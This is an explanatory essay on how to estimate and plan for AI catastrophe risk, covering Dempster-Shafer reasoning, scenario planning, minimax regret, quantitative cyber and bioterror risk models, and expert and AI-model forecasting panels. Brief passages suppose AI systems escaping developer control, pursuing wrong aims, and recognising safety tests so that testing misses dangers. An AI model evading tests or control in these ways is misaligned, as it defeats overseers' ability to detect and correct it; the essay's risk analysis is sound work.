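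He also concedes that Belief and Plausibility are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts may estimate them less well than probabilities, with which they have had more practice. A wider review by Kutej and Rass (2026), *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, finds that precise probabilities can seem misleadingly objective when knowledge is poor, but that methods such as Dempster–Shafer theory depend heavily on the analyst's choices and have no universal standard of calibration. Lohn's two questions seem more useful than the arithmetic that combines their answers.

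### What a high Plausibility leaves undecided

Lohn suggests that "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" may motivate more aggressive policy. But ignorance raises the Plausibility of every outcome. For the expert who assigns 0.001 to catastrophe, 0.003 to no catastrophe and 0.996 to ignorance, the Plausibility of catastrophe is 99.7% and the Plausibility of no catastrophe is 99.9%. Someone who opposed a restriction could cite the second figure with equal justification.

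The range between Belief and Plausibility is enough to settle some decisions about the die but not others. Suppose a ticket pays $6 if a star comes up. The ticket is worth $1 on average if the die has one star and $4 if it has four. The player should buy it for less than $1 and refuse to pay more than $4. Between those prices, whether to buy depends on the hidden sides.

The range can be far too wide to guide decisions about AI. To pass the break-even test, a $100 billion measure must lower extinction risk by at least 1.25 in a million. Suppose it would remove one ten-thousandth of whatever risk exists. At the ignorant expert's Belief of 0.1%, the reduction is 0.1 in a million and the measure fails. At the Plausibility of 99.7%, the reduction is about 100 in a million and the measure easily passes. The measure would also pass at the expert's 25%, but using that figure alone would conceal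 how little evidence there was.

### Planning for several futures

Other critics doubt that a better description of the odds would help much. The economist Tim Harford argues in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) that an accurate forecast is often both unlikely and insufficient. In an example he takes from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning, planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but hadn't thought seriously about what kind of machines would supply it. Even with a perfectly accurate forecast, they might not have foreseen laptops and games consoles, so Harford thinks they should have hired a science-fiction writer.

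A correct p(doom) of 10% would have the same defect, since a government could not use it to decide whether to prepare for an engineered virus, a hacked power grid or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. But the writer's help would also have been limited, because a good writer could have imagined dozens of machines besides the laptop, and the company could not have built them all.

Scenario planning is a more orderly way to do what Harford recommends. Planners describe several contrasting futures and test each policy against all of them. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five. They range from "Slow Burn", in which progress slows and security measures contain most harms, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at nearly every mental task and systems with the wrong aims pose severe risks. By design, the report gives no likelihoods.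 The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* uses four scenarios.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compares planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI) with military planning. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and Sarma and colleagues would plan for AGI in the same way. They define AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They would use forecasts to help planners choose and update scenarios, and they think forecasts would be more useful if they also showed how the outlook changes under different policies.

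Sarma and colleagues separate measures that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives from those whose value depends on the date. Government expertise and the ability to test AI systems would be valuable whether AGI came in 2030 or 2050. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends on AGI coming soon. Sarma and colleagues also take seriously the drawbacks of preparing too early, including rules that favour large companies over start-ups and research that nobody pursues. They warn that pointing to catastrophic risks can justify almost any amount of precaution.

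They also want governments to specify what would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. This could happen quickly. The Government Office for Science cites figures from the evaluation organisation METR showing that the length of software task leading models complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, it would have reached 80 hours, or two working weeks, by about the end of October 2026, and a government that reviewed its plans once a year could easily have reconsidered them too late.

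Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to turn scenarios into a list of things a government must be able to do. They begin with a failure of ordinary risk ranking. The UK prepared for influenza, which it considered the likeliest pandemic and which topped its risk register from 2008 to 2020. Those preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, so the country was poorly prepared for Covid-19, which spread that way.

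Their scenarios cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. Within each group they vary three features, including whether anyone intended the harm, so that the scenarios don't all look alike. For each government capability, they then ask whether it would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how effective it would be and what harm it might do to others.

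So far they have rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, at most twice each, and they did the rating themselves. In this pilot, bringing the responsible institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried. If that result holds up, governments could start on both before agreeing how likely a catastrophe is. The exception to this ranking was a rule that counted only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Bringing institutions together did so in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use did so in 32%, the highest share.

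Such a ranking is not neutral, even without probabilities. If every scenario counts equally, the planners' choice of scenarios implicitly sets the weights, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. Twelve of the 15 scenarios that the US government once used for emergency planning involved terrorism. A capability that helped only against terrorists would have scored 80%, as if officials expected four in five emergencies to be terrorist attacks.

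### Choosing by regret

Scenario planning is easiest to apply to measures that help in nearly every future. A halt to AI development could be the best policy in one future and very harmful in another, so planners need a rule for weighing these outcomes. One option is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. The regret of a policy in a given future is its loss there minus the loss of the best policy for that future. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest, and it doesn't use probabilities.

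The losses below are invented for illustration. Staged testing means that a system must pass safety tests before each wider release.

| Policy | Loss if AI is harmless | Loss if AI is dangerous | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Staged testing | 5 | 30 | 5 | 20 | **20** |
| Halt | 40 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Staged testing has the smallest maximum regret. It is not the best policy in either future, but it is never far behind the best.

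*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that minimax regret is easy to confuse with maximin, which selects the policy with the least bad worst case. Here maximin also selects testing, whose worst loss is 30. But if the loss from a halt in the harmless future were 25 instead of 40, maximin would select the halt, while minimax regret would still select testing, because the largest regret would be 20 for testing and 25 for the halt. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which concerns climate economics, describes maximin as often too conservative. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) points out that decision theory does not establish that either rule is better than minimising expected loss.

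Expected loss weights each loss by its probability. If *p* is the probability that AI is dangerous, the expected losses are:

- no rule: 100*p*
- staged testing: 5 + 25*p*
- halt: 40 − 30*p*

Testing is better than no rule when *p* is above 5/75, or about 7%, and better than a halt when *p* is below 35/55, or about 64%. Two officials who put the danger at 10% and 60% can therefore support the same policy, and they don't need to settle whether the true figure is 20% or 30%. Someone who puts the danger at 1%, however, should still prefer no rule. Precision matters only near 7% and 64%, and even there a mistake does little harm, because the two best policies have almost equal expected losses.

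Lohn's example of two experts shows how the method of combining opinions can change the decision. Each expert would choose testing. An analyst who pooled their views would get 17% and also choose testing, but one who used Dempster's rule would get 4.2% and choose no rule. Yager's rule gives a range of 3% to 32% if Belief and Plausibility are treated as limits on the probability, which Lohn says is not always legitimate. That range excludes a halt but doesn't settle whether to choose testing or no rule.

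All these results depend on the assumed losses:

| Change to the first table | Smallest maximum regret | Testing has the lowest expected loss when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| None | Testing (20) | 7% to 64% |
| Testing misses most dangers, so its loss if AI is dangerous is 80 | Halt (40) | 20% to 33% |
| A halt costs 25 if AI is harmless | Testing (20) | 7% to 50% |
| Every loss if AI is dangerous is 100 times larger | Halt (40) | 0.07% to 1.7% |

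The last row matters most for the argument about extinction. If "dangerous" means that everyone may die, a loss only 20 times the cost of testing is much too small. With losses 100 times larger, someone who puts the danger at 10% should choose a halt and someone who puts it at 1% should choose testing, so their disagreement matters again. Testing could also realistically miss most dangers, since models may recognise the tests.

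The decision also depends on which futures the planner includes. Suppose a planner using the larger losses adds a future in which AI would have prevented some other catastrophe. Its losses are 0 with no rule, 500 with testing and 5,000 with a halt. The halt's maximum regret rises from 40 to 5,000, and testing becomes the best choice again with a maximum regret of 2,000. This happens no matter how unlikely the added future is, so someone could reverse the decision by thinking of a sufficiently terrible story, as in Pascal's mugging. A planner who leaves out such a story because it is far-fetched is making a judgment about probability.

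Dominitz and Manski say the list of futures should be realistic, neither ignoring credible information nor assuming knowledge that nobody has. In climate research, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) approaches this by building 100 versions of a climate-economy model from published work. It uses probabilities for the uncertain quantities within each version and minimax regret to choose a policy across the versions. It concludes that robustness favours faster cuts in emissions. A planner setting AI policy could use the same method but would have much less to put into it. The British scenarios describe five futures in words and assign no losses to any policy, so the planner would have to supply the numbers that decide the result.

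## The case for combining forecasts with evidence about specific systems

The break-even test needs Δp, the amount by which a measure lowers the probability of a disaster, and neither a p(doom) nor a set of scenarios supplies it. Some researchers try to estimate Δp for one harm at a time. They ask how much the yearly chance of a particular harm would rise if AI systems could pass a particular test, and how much a particular safeguard would lower it again. The answers are conditional forecasts, probabilities that assume some other event happens or someone adopts some policy. Sarma and colleagues want more of these forecasts.

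### From a test result to a loss

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities and add the safeguards their own rules require when a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) objects that these tests measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A high score on a hacking test doesn't show how many criminals would use the model, whom they would attack or what the victims would lose. The team, from the research organisation SaferAI, wants AI to follow aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent a safe landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

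Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a harm and a few representative ways it could happen.
2. Break each one into stages and quantities that somebody could estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of AI ability, such as test scores.
5. Estimate how each score would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates, including the uncertainty in each.

For cyberattacks, the calculation is

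yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 1,000 attackers make ten attempts each a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000. The yearly loss is $50 million. If AI attracts 20% more attackers and raises both the attempts per attacker and the success rate by half, the loss grows by a factor of 1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.7, to $135 million. On a logarithmic scale, attempts per attacker and the success rate each account for 41% of the increase, and new attackers for 18%. A safeguard that returned the success rate to 5% would reduce the loss to $90 million, so it would be worth up to $45 million a year.

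The chance of success is usually a product too, because an attacker has to get through several stages. Murray and colleagues ask for the chance of passing each stage given success at the one before. This avoids treating the stages as independent, the mistake Silver made about Trump's nomination. Where there are no data, they ask experts to give a best guess and a range separately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. Monte Carlo simulation then draws many random values from the ranges to produce a distribution of possible losses.

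*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) borrows a similar approach from engineering. It combines a systematic search for hazards, a way to trace each hazard's causes and effects, and a procedure for recording uncertainty and the assessor's reasoning. According to Murray and colleagues, it places likelihoods in bands that span orders of magnitude. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better than exact percentages do, but a safeguard that halved a risk might leave it in the same band.

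### Models of cybercrime losses

Even harm without AI can be difficult to estimate. Published figures for the yearly cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 of these figures for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, and then made their own estimate, mainly from surveys of victims. They estimate a total of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The total includes about $200 billion in individuals' losses, $200 billion in businesses' losses and repairs, and $100 billion in spending on defence.

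If AI increased cybercrime by 20%, annual losses would rise by about $100 billion, enough for some AI companies to consider extra safeguards. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too incomplete for anyone to detect such an increase directly. A model that predicts a 20% increase could therefore be wrong for years without anyone noticing, although a prediction of a tenfold increase could soon be disproved.

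*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the SaferAI method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving attackers access) to espionage by leading states. The AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine models, most of all for phishing. AI brought in more attackers in some models and made attacks more successful or more damaging in others, so a safeguard aimed at only one of these effects would miss much of the risk.

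The evidence for these results is limited. Nine human experts estimated AI's effects for one kind of attack, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts. On the ransom attack, which both groups assessed, the imaginary experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the imaginary experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

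The reduction in loss that two of the models attributed to AI may partly reflect a flaw in the simulation. The simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline, and cutting off the high end of a range lowers its average. The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions, and its models leave out how defenders might respond.

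*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates one harm in two ways, which provides a rough check on both estimates. The study concerns data-destroying worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers on their own. In a small survey of 17 to 21 people per round, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) considered a future in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to do the hardest part of the work. They were asked to assume that developers released the AI openly and without safeguards.

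Multiplying estimates of attackers' abilities, their willingness to attack and the likely damage gave an increase in losses of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. But when respondents estimated total yearly losses directly, the median expert estimate rose from a baseline of $15 billion to $67 billion, and the median superforecaster estimate rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. The gap is partly because the step-by-step model covers only the first major worm. Halstead and Righetti also find the direct baselines implausible, because the two worst worms of this kind between 2009 and 2025 did about $11 billion of damage in total, or less than $1 billion a year.

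Estimates of the ratio varied less across the different questions, with AI increasing the risk three to five times. But a government comparing costs and benefits also needs to know the level of risk. A fourfold increase adds $3 billion a year to a baseline of $1 billion, and $45 billion to a baseline of $15 billion.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about this kind of model, would rather ask experts for the total damage than multiply fixed numbers. The commenter argues that multiplying may miss how profitable attacks attract more attackers and how heavy losses make defenders spend more. The criticism is sensible, but the survey on worms shows that experts' direct estimates can be very far from the historical record. Asking experts for both the total and the separate numbers would at least show whether the two estimates conflict.

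A detailed model can also make a danger look less likely. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (2026) estimates that to cause $100 billion of damage, an attack would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, with damage of about $140 per person per day. That is roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any cyberattack on a power grid has caused. The analysis also found no single technical obstacle whose removal would make such an attack possible.

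### The study of AI-enabled epidemics

In the largest study of this kind, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The participants estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then said how their estimates would change if AI reached various levels of ability, and if companies and governments adopted certain safeguards.

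In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers.

The study tested the safeguards under a different condition, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to complete a demanding laboratory task. The safeguards were measures to stop users from getting around a model's refusals, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. They lowered the median estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. The study's headline results do not include an estimate of how much the safeguards would lower the 1.5%.

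An epidemic that meets the definition kills at least 100,000 people. The last column converts the probabilities into expected deaths using an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the figure Luca Righetti used in a related model of epidemics that kill more than 10,000.

| Condition | Yearly probability | Expected deaths a year at 100,000 per epidemic | Expected deaths a year at 2.5 million per epidemic |
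|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 300 | 7,500 |
| AI matches top virologists on the test | 1.5% | 1,500 | 37,500 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to do the laboratory task | 1.25% | 1,250 | 31,250 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 400 | 10,000 |

On these figures, AI that matches the virologists adds between 1,200 and 30,000 expected deaths a year. Under the laboratory condition, the safeguards prevent between 850 and 21,250 of them. At $10 million a life, the safeguards would be worth at least $8.5 billion a year. Officials could compare that with the cost of screening orders without first agreeing on a p(doom). The comparison is approximate because the difference between two medians may not equal the median expert's estimate of the difference.

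Someone who gives the two main figures, a 0.3% chance of the epidemic overall and a 1.5% chance if AI matches the virologists, must also think there is at most a 20% chance that AI will match them in time to matter. A higher chance would by itself put the overall risk above 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025.

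### When experts misjudge the condition

Taken literally, the experts' conditional answers implied that they should raise their estimates to about 1.5% on learning of o3's result. A second survey suggests that specialists did not think the danger had grown so much. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports forecasts from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, made after the non-profit Active Site approached the institute in August 2025. The median probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the participants differed and the new definition also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage.

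Active Site was running a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to complete a set of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could use the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The forecasters predicted the results in advance:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
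| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Beginners who completed all three main tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected AI to help a great deal, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although with only 17 of them the ranking is uncertain. Answering an expert's questions about an experiment is evidently a different ability from guiding a beginner through one. The trial was also small. The percentages correspond to about five successes in one group and four in the other, so the result is compatible with AI having doubled the success rate but very hard to reconcile with a fivefold improvement.

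After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimates of the outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Forecasters' median estimate of the risk would be 0.7% if the trial were repeated with newer models and a quarter of the AI group succeeded, compared with only 5% of the other group.

This episode counts against relying on the 1.5% figure, but it also shows an advantage of such forecasts over p(doom). Forecasters predicted a result that a trial could check within months, learned they were wrong and revised their estimates of the larger danger. The last step, from laboratory skill to an outbreak, still rests on judgment that no trial has tested.

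A conditional forecast can also be accurate but misleading about causes. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking whether the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes because a bad economy helps them win, even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, in a future where AI soon matches top virologists, laboratory equipment may also be cheaper and more people may know how to use it. The risk would be higher in that future, but removing the AI would not bring the risk all the way back to 0.3%.

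A forecaster can reduce this problem by holding other factors constant. Ten factors with two values each produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to assess but manageable for an AI forecaster. According to Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but about a year ago they did significantly worse on conditional ones. The institute is testing their causal reasoning in *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can restart from the same position after changing one thing. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a regularly updated set of forecasts by AI models, already includes questions about how risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

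### How errors multiply

An estimate made by multiplying several guesses is still a guess. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) is a good test of how serious this problem is, because every input to its model is published. The model covers one route to disaster, an epidemic that an individual or a very small group causes on purpose. For each level of training, it multiplies the number of people by the share with the necessary skill, the share who could also carry out the rest of a plan, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the disease spreads and the number of deaths if it does.

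Suppose trials showed that AI raised the share of science graduates with the necessary skill by ten percentage points and also gave competent help with planning. Righetti estimates that the yearly probability of such an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 146 to 35,000 deaths without the AI and from 1,200 to 305,000 with it.

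Ranges of this size are normal for a product of six uncertain numbers. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors were independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about

3^√6 ≈ 15

in either direction, so its range would span a factor of more than 200. If one pessimistic or optimistic assumption affected all six numbers in the same way, the product could be wrong by 3⁶, or 729.

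Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are also medians. Cost-benefit analysis requires the average, which is higher because of the small chance of a very deadly epidemic. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as the ranges roughly suggest, the averages are about four times as high, or 8,000 and 56,000. The choice between median and average therefore matters more here than many disagreements about AI.

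Readers can also use the model to see which guesses matter most. Righetti assumes that more people would attempt an attack if they knew AI had improved their chances, and so doubles the share who would try among everyone except people with doctorates in laboratory biology. With Righetti's central figures, removing this doubling lowers the probability with AI from about 1.1% to 0.7%. Nearly half of the increase with AI therefore comes from an assumption about motives, which no test of an AI system can check. In separate simulations, Righetti found that raising either the skill or the willingness of science graduates had a moderate effect, while raising both had a much larger one.

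That is the best reply to the objection, because a critic of this model can challenge the doubling and see how the result changes, whereas a critic of a 10% p(doom) can only say that it seems too high. Righetti considers the evidence strongest on the number of people and the severity of epidemics, and weakest on how many would want to cause one and whether the disease would spread. Better evidence would help most on those last two questions.

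Agreement among reviewers is less reassuring because they had read an earlier draft with Righetti's reasoning. Six experts and five superforecasters gave medians close to Righetti's, with expected deaths rising from 2,000 to 8,000. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, including Kapoor, argued in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that assessing this danger requires both a sound account of how AI could increase it and a robust way to test that account. Righetti's model gives a clear account, but trials like Active Site's can test only part of it.

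### Harms that nobody has listed

A step-by-step model covers only the paths its authors thought of. Adding up the nine cybercrime models would not give the total effect of AI on cybercrime, and the SaferAI team says entirely new kinds of attack would require a different approach. Modeling more paths helps, but eventually there are too many to estimate carefully.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a permanent process for extending the list. One group writes detailed stories about catastrophes, including their causes and what might limit the damage. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each story is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats. The two groups stay independent, which seems wise because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are poorly placed to judge how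 likely it is.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their starting point is a standard insurance model in which total losses are the sum of the losses from a random number of events. In its simplest form,

expected yearly loss = events per year × average loss per event

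Suppose history contains one $10 billion AI disaster every ten years, for an expected loss of $1 billion a year. The writers then imagine a $400 billion disaster that has never happened, and the underwriters expect it once every 200 years. That adds $2 billion a year, so an analyst who relied only on history would have missed two-thirds of the known risk. The total still includes nothing for disasters that nobody has imagined. Writing more scenarios adds some of them, but nobody can tell how many remain.

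The process could also calm exaggerated fears. Once someone lists every event a frightening story requires, so many may be unlikely that an underwriter gives the story almost no weight. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under reasonable assumptions about the cost of the work, the process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than those based on history alone. This result depends on the underwriters judging the stories reasonably well.

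Their main precedent is American terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed description of a hypothetical attack, such as a bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta, and asks what they would have to pay. Insurers can answer because they know which buildings and workers they cover. But the government doesn't ask them how likely the attack is. Underwriters assessing an AI catastrophe would have to estimate both its probability and the losses, with no past claims to work from.

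Researchers have also done little to test the approach on the largest dangers. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI, but have tried it mainly on cyberattacks. Righetti's main estimates use a range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths per epidemic, and the top of that range is just over 1% of the 800 million deaths that would count as a global catastrophe. A government could use these studies to decide whether to require screening of orders for genetic material, but it would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction.

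## How forecasts of AI catastrophe are made and how accurate they have been

Published forecasts of the chance of an AI disaster by 2030 range from 0.0001% to 21.5%. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about AI, but much of it arises because the organisers asked different people about disasters of very different sizes, and because some reported the mean answer and others the median.

### The 2022 tournament

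Between June and October 2022, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended a month before ChatGPT appeared. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute put them into teams, where they wrote out arguments and revised their forecasts over four stages. For questions about years after 2030, the institute rewarded them for predicting one another's answers, a method Narayanan and Kapoor criticise.

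Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the definitions. "Extinction" included any case in which AI reduced the world's population below 5,000. "Catastrophe" meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median answers were:

| Forecasters | Event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
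| AI experts | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', and few people changed their minds after months of discussion. Only about 30 AI experts answered. Disagreements between individual forecasters were much larger than the difference between the medians. The highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one.

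The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried. The top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts overall. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, these results favour the lower estimates. But the superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting what other superforecasters thought. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so they may have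 scored well because they knew their colleagues.

The superforecasters took AI seriously despite their low estimates. Both groups gave it the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. The only exception was a question about allocating $50 billion in a world that did not yet spend anything on these threats. In the survey after the tournament, superforecasters put nuclear war first on that question and AI second. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded at present but would still spend less on it in total than on nuclear war. This is consistent with the break-even test.

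### Two expert panels

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has produced lower figures than the AI experts gave in 2022. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and the general public. Superforecasters also take part. In the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The definition of a catastrophe, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, was almost the same as in the tournament.

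The tournament's AI experts had given 5% by 2050 and 12% by 2100. The drop since then may mean that experts have become less worried, or it may only reflect who answered, because the two panels had different members and LEAP includes more kinds of specialist.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. The median expert put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 1% in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. For catastrophe by 2030, the estimates were 0.08% and 1%, a larger relative difference. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a larger one killed a tenth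 of humanity.

A panel organised by researchers at MIT and elsewhere gave far higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a study using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk within their expertise, they divided a total probability of 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

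If governments and companies took no new measures, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures, the estimates for the top two risks fell to 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%.

The threshold for catastrophe was much lower than in the other exercises. An event would count if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the collapse of democracy around the world. If cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, as GovAI estimates, AI could reach the financial threshold without causing any deaths by raising that cost by a fifth for one year.

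Adding up the 24 probabilities would be a mistake because the categories overlap and the outcomes are probably correlated. For example, an AI that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong under both of the top two categories. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

The description of "pragmatic" measures was also brief, so each expert may have imagined a different set. The drop of nine or ten percentage points in the top risks suggests that experts think policy can help a good deal, but an official could not use that figure as the Δp of any actual law.

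### Forecasts by AI models

Every week, four of the most capable AI models search the web, choose what to read, and submit probabilities with short explanations to AIRO, the institute's automated dashboard. When it launched in September 2026, the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports four AI models' forecasts of the chance that AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of humanity. The median forecast was 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 (three times the LEAP experts' figure) and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Opus 5 was the outlier, because a median of 6% means that the other two forecasts average 6%, and since neither is above 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Without Opus 5, the median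 would be between 6% and 7.5%.

To estimate the effect of faster progress, each model first predicts the highest score that any AI will have in six months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. It then forecasts the risks again, assuming the score reaches a level that it predicted had a one-in-four chance of being exceeded. Under this assumption, the estimated risk of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

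That increase is small compared with the twelvefold difference between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios, but a somewhat higher test score next March is also a much smaller change than AI that outperforms people at nearly everything by 2030.

The dashboard is useful because it can show within a week whether an incident or a new model has changed the forecasts, and because the forecasting models can answer far more questions than a human panel would tolerate. However, models that search the web can find the LEAP results and the arguments behind them, so their agreement with human experts would be weak evidence that the experts are right.

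### How the question changes the answer

Forecasts depend heavily on whether the question is about extinction or a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. AI experts in the tournament gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe by 2030 was 100 times as likely as extinction. Some participants argued that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that AI might make the Earth uninhabitable while pursuing some other goal, which would kill people in remote places without AI having to find them.

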